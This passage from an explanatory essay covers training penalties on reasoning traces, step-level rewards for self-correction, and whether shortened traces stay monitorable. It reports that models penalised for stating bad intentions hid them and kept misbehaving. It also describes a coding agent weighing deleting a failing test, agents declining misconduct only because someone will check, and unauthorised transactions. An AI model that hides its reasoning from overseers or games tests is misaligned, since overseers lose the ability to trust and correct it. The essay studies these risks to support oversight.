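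SWAP also rewards progress, but only when a step raises ℓ above its previous maximum. As with Yue and colleagues' step rewards, most of the gain from the correction at s4 only makes up for what the model lost at s2, so the correction would earn ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6), or 0.15.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SWAP shortened traces by 56.3% and raised average accuracy on six tests from 42.3% to 46.5%. Applying the same fixed penalty to every step shortened traces further but raised average accuracy to only 42.7%. On AIME 2024, the model scored 25.2% with the fixed penalty and 34.0% with SWAP.

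The researchers checked their measure by deleting single steps from correct traces and letting the model continue. Deleting a step that had made a lot of progress lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a step that had made little.

In practice, however, SWAP doesn't usually separate a mistake from its repair, because its steps are about 350 tokens long. All of trace A would fit inside one step. With single sentences as steps instead, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 86.5% to 79.3%.

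### Whether shorter traces still inform an overseer

A penalty could remove text that an overseer needs without reducing accuracy. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason to expect traces to become less useful for monitoring.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters under three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for responses shorter than others to the same problem.

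Their first measure was how well a trace helps another model predict what the reasoning model will answer on a similar question. If the predictor is right a(no) of the time without the trace and a(cot) of the time with it, the score is

(a(cot) − a(no)) ÷ (1 − a(no))

A trace that raised the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 72% would score 0.12 ÷ 0.40, or 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In the worst cases it fell from 38.4% to about 21% as traces became around 70% shorter. But one model's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% even though its traces were 65% shorter.

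Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent. Before training, one model predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels. Afterwards, its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched patients' glucose levels. A longer trace couldn't have solved this, because the model gave different answers to the same question.

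The second measure was whether a monitor reading only the trace could tell that something had influenced the answer, such as a user's political views or a remark about what most doctors believe. The monitor mostly kept this ability, although it could decline when training made the traces far shorter.

These results are reassuring about influences that a model can disclose in a sentence. They are less informative about retractions, since neither measure shows whether the shorter traces still include them.

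### Rewarding the correction

If penalties on withdrawn steps discourage repairs, developers could reward the repairs instead. A single reward for the whole response does this badly because it treats right and wrong steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions that reached the right answer, while 49.9% of the steps were right in the rest. Rewarding steps separately improved accuracy and reduced the loops of self-correction that other training methods produced.

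*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) goes further and trains models to prefer a correction to the step that would otherwise have followed the mistake. The method, SFS-DPO, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to prefer a right step to a wrong one. In the second, it sees a solution that already contains a wrong step and two possible continuations:

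- c, which points out the mistake and gives the right step
- e, which continues from the mistake

In the counting problem, the solution so far would be s1 and s2. Continuation c would be "Wait, 3 × 34 is 102, so there are 33", and e would be "Together that makes 84". Training minimises

−log σ(β × log(π(c) ÷ π₀(c)) − β × log(π(e) ÷ π₀(e)))

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen reference model, both given the question and the steps so far. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. If the two models start out identical, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the correction four times as likely and the continuation from the mistake half as likely. If β is 1, the value of σ is then 8 ÷ 9 and the loss falls to 0.12.

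The wrong step appears only as context, so the objective never rewards the model for writing it, and the first stage makes such steps less likely. Unlike a bonus for each correction, the objective therefore gives the model no incentive to make mistakes just to correct them.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Step-DPO is an earlier method that closely matches the first stage alone. For the last column, GPT-4o added an explanation of the mistake to each correction in the training data.

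| Model | Before (%) | Step-DPO (%) | SFS-DPO (%) | SFS-DPO with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 49.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 50.9 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 65.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
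| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68.9 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the seven models, Step-DPO gained 1.4 points, and learning to correct added another 1.0, or 1.3 with explanations. These gains are modest but consistent, and some may come from the extra training in the second stage.

Models that correct themselves less often can still be more accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two earlier methods taught the model to flag 50% and 55% of its wrong steps, and the resulting models scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH. SFS-DPO's models flagged only 33% to 36% of their wrong steps but scored 51.0% and 51.7%. The earlier methods may have taught the model to imitate the form of a correction whether or not it needed one.

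One example shows that learned corrections can be useful but untidy. A custodian has five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the question is what percentage of the working day this takes. The untrained model got 250%, identified this as impossible, and kept repeating the same calculation. The trained model also got 250% and first wrongly attributed the error to multiplying by 100. It then identified the actual error, which was counting the hours in one day instead of five, and reached the right answer of 50%. A penalty on each withdrawn step would have applied to the failed diagnosis that came before the successful one.

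*First Try Matters* (2025) gives a reason not to expect too much from training on corrections. It built five training sets from about 6,000 problems, with the share of traces that corrected a wrong answer ranging from 0% to 100%. The remaining traces only confirmed a right answer. Raising that share brought no extra benefit, and the improvement from training came mainly from better first answers. But these models imitated whole traces, whereas SFS-DPO trains specifically on what to do after a mistake.

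A reward can also distinguish good revisions from bad ones. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answer before and after a revision. It rewards fixing a wrong answer and mildly penalises a revision that doesn't help. It also penalises revising an answer that was already right, most strongly if the revision makes it wrong. This discourages needless revisions without discouraging repairs. A right first answer must still earn at least as much reward as a repaired one, or the model could gain by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them.

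### Penalties and candour

Penalising a withdrawn plan to misbehave also risks teaching the model to hide such plans. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for stating bad intentions mostly made it hide them, and much of the misbehaviour continued.

OpenAI still tries to avoid such penalties. In a 2026 announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company said it doesn't penalise misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that traces stay useful for monitoring. But it had found that some of its training accidentally graded the traces of models it later released. OpenAI's analysis found no clear evidence that these models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence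 removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has made the mistake of training against its models' reasoning traces more than once. A misleading trace could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and developers who train later models on such traces could teach them to mislead too. Redwood Research adds that the claims in Anthropic's risk report don't currently depend much on reading traces.

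In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called preserving the ability to monitor traces a core goal of its research. It also stressed the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its trace.

Something similar could happen with ordinary mistakes. A model penalised for writing the wrong 34 might learn to count more carefully, or to leave its counts out of the trace. The experiments on stated intentions don't show how likely this is, because a model gains nothing by hiding an arithmetic mistake unless the overseer penalises it.

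### Misconduct considered and declined

Suppose a coding agent considers deleting a failing test but fixes the code instead. A monitor that looks only for mentions of misconduct would flag this trace, even though the agent decided against deleting the test, as its developers would want.

Weighing an option differs from intending it mostly in what follows. An agent that is only weighing an option compares it with others and leaves the choice open, but once it has settled on one, it plans how to carry it out or acts on it. So an overseer can check here too whether later steps depend on the option, looking at the agent's action instead of a final answer.

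| What the agent writes | What it does | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| "I could delete the test, but the user wants the code fixed." | Fixes the code | Considered and declined |
| "I'll delete the test." Then: "No, the user wants the code fixed." | Fixes the code | Intended, then retracted |
| "I could delete the test, but the user wants the code fixed." | Deletes the test | Declined in words only |
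| "I'd delete the test, but someone will check." | Fixes the code | Declined only because of oversight |

The second trace shows a worse tendency than the first, even though both end well. The fourth is also more worrying than the first, because the agent's only reason for declining would disappear if it thought nobody would check. An agent's stated reason for declining is therefore worth recording along with the decision, although it may not be the real one.

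It is unclear how recent system cards, developers' reports on new models, count misconduct that a model considers but rejects. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra describes misaligned actions that models performed, such as unauthorised transactions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate category, "verbalized metagaming", for reasoning in the trace about how the model will be graded or rewarded. These categories do not establish whether a trace in which the model considers deleting a test and then rejects the idea counts as a failure, a success or neither.

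In an article on metagaming, OpenAI wrote that such reasoning does no harm in itself but is worth studying, partly because a model would need it to get around safeguards. Developers could treat declined misconduct similarly, reporting it separately from misconduct that a model intended or carried out. A rising rate of declined misconduct would be a reason to investigate even if the number of bad actions stayed the same.

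Overseers should be more reluctant to penalise a model in training when it raises misconduct and then rejects it. A penalty on a whole trace makes the model less likely to write the sentence that rejects the misconduct, as well as the one that raises it.

### A rule for deciding when to flag a step

False alarms and missed errors do more harm in some uses than in others, so the same withdrawn step can deserve a flag in one use and not in another. A simple calculation, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, makes this precise.

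Let q be the probability that a withdrawn step is a live error, M the cost of missing a live error, and F the cost of a false alarm. If the overseer doesn't flag the step, the expected cost is qM. If the overseer flags it, the expected cost is (1 − q)F. Flagging is cheaper when

qM > (1 − q)F, which is the same as q > F ÷ (F + M)

In training, flagging a step means penalising it. A false alarm then costs more than it does when someone is checking an answer, because it can teach the model to avoid useful exploration or to hide its doubts. Suppose that q is 0.2 in both cases:

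| Use | M | F | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Flag |
| Training | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Don't flag |

Now suppose the overseer first runs a check, such as a search for later steps that reuse the withdrawn claim. The check catches 80% of live errors and wrongly flags 10% of harmless steps. Of 100 withdrawn steps, 20 are live errors and 80 are harmless:

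| Result of the check | Live errors | Harmless steps | New value of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a problem | 16 | 8 | 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67 |
| Finds nothing | 4 | 72 | 4 ÷ 76 = 0.05 |

The first value is above both thresholds and the second is below both, so the overseer should flag the step if the check finds a problem and pass it otherwise, both in training and when checking an answer.

The check also lowers the expected loss per step, from 0.8 to 0.48 when checking an answer and from 2.0 to 0.8 in training. It is worth running if the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is less than the reduction, which is 0.32 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. By these numbers, a good check is worth more in training, where penalising steps indiscriminately does the most harm.

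At the same false-alarm rate, the two uses agree only if the check catches more than 64% of live errors. If it caught half of them instead of 80%, a step that passed would still have a 0.12 chance of being a live error, which is above the threshold for checking an answer but below the one for training.

Agreement also depends on how common live errors are. If q were 0.05 to begin with, a step that failed the original check would have a 0.30 probability of being a live error. That probability would justify a closer look at the answer, but not a penalty in training.

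When an action is irreversible, M may be so large that a monitor should flag even a step that passes the check. If M is 1,000 and F is 5, the threshold is about 0.005, well below 0.05. The monitor should then hold the action until someone has reviewed it.

The rule treats q and the check's accuracy as fixed, which is reasonable for a single finished trace, but training changes both. If the check searches for reused numbers, a model might learn to finish its corrections, or to stop writing the numbers down. A developer who uses such a check in training would have to keep measuring its accuracy on new traces, against labels that the reward doesn't use.
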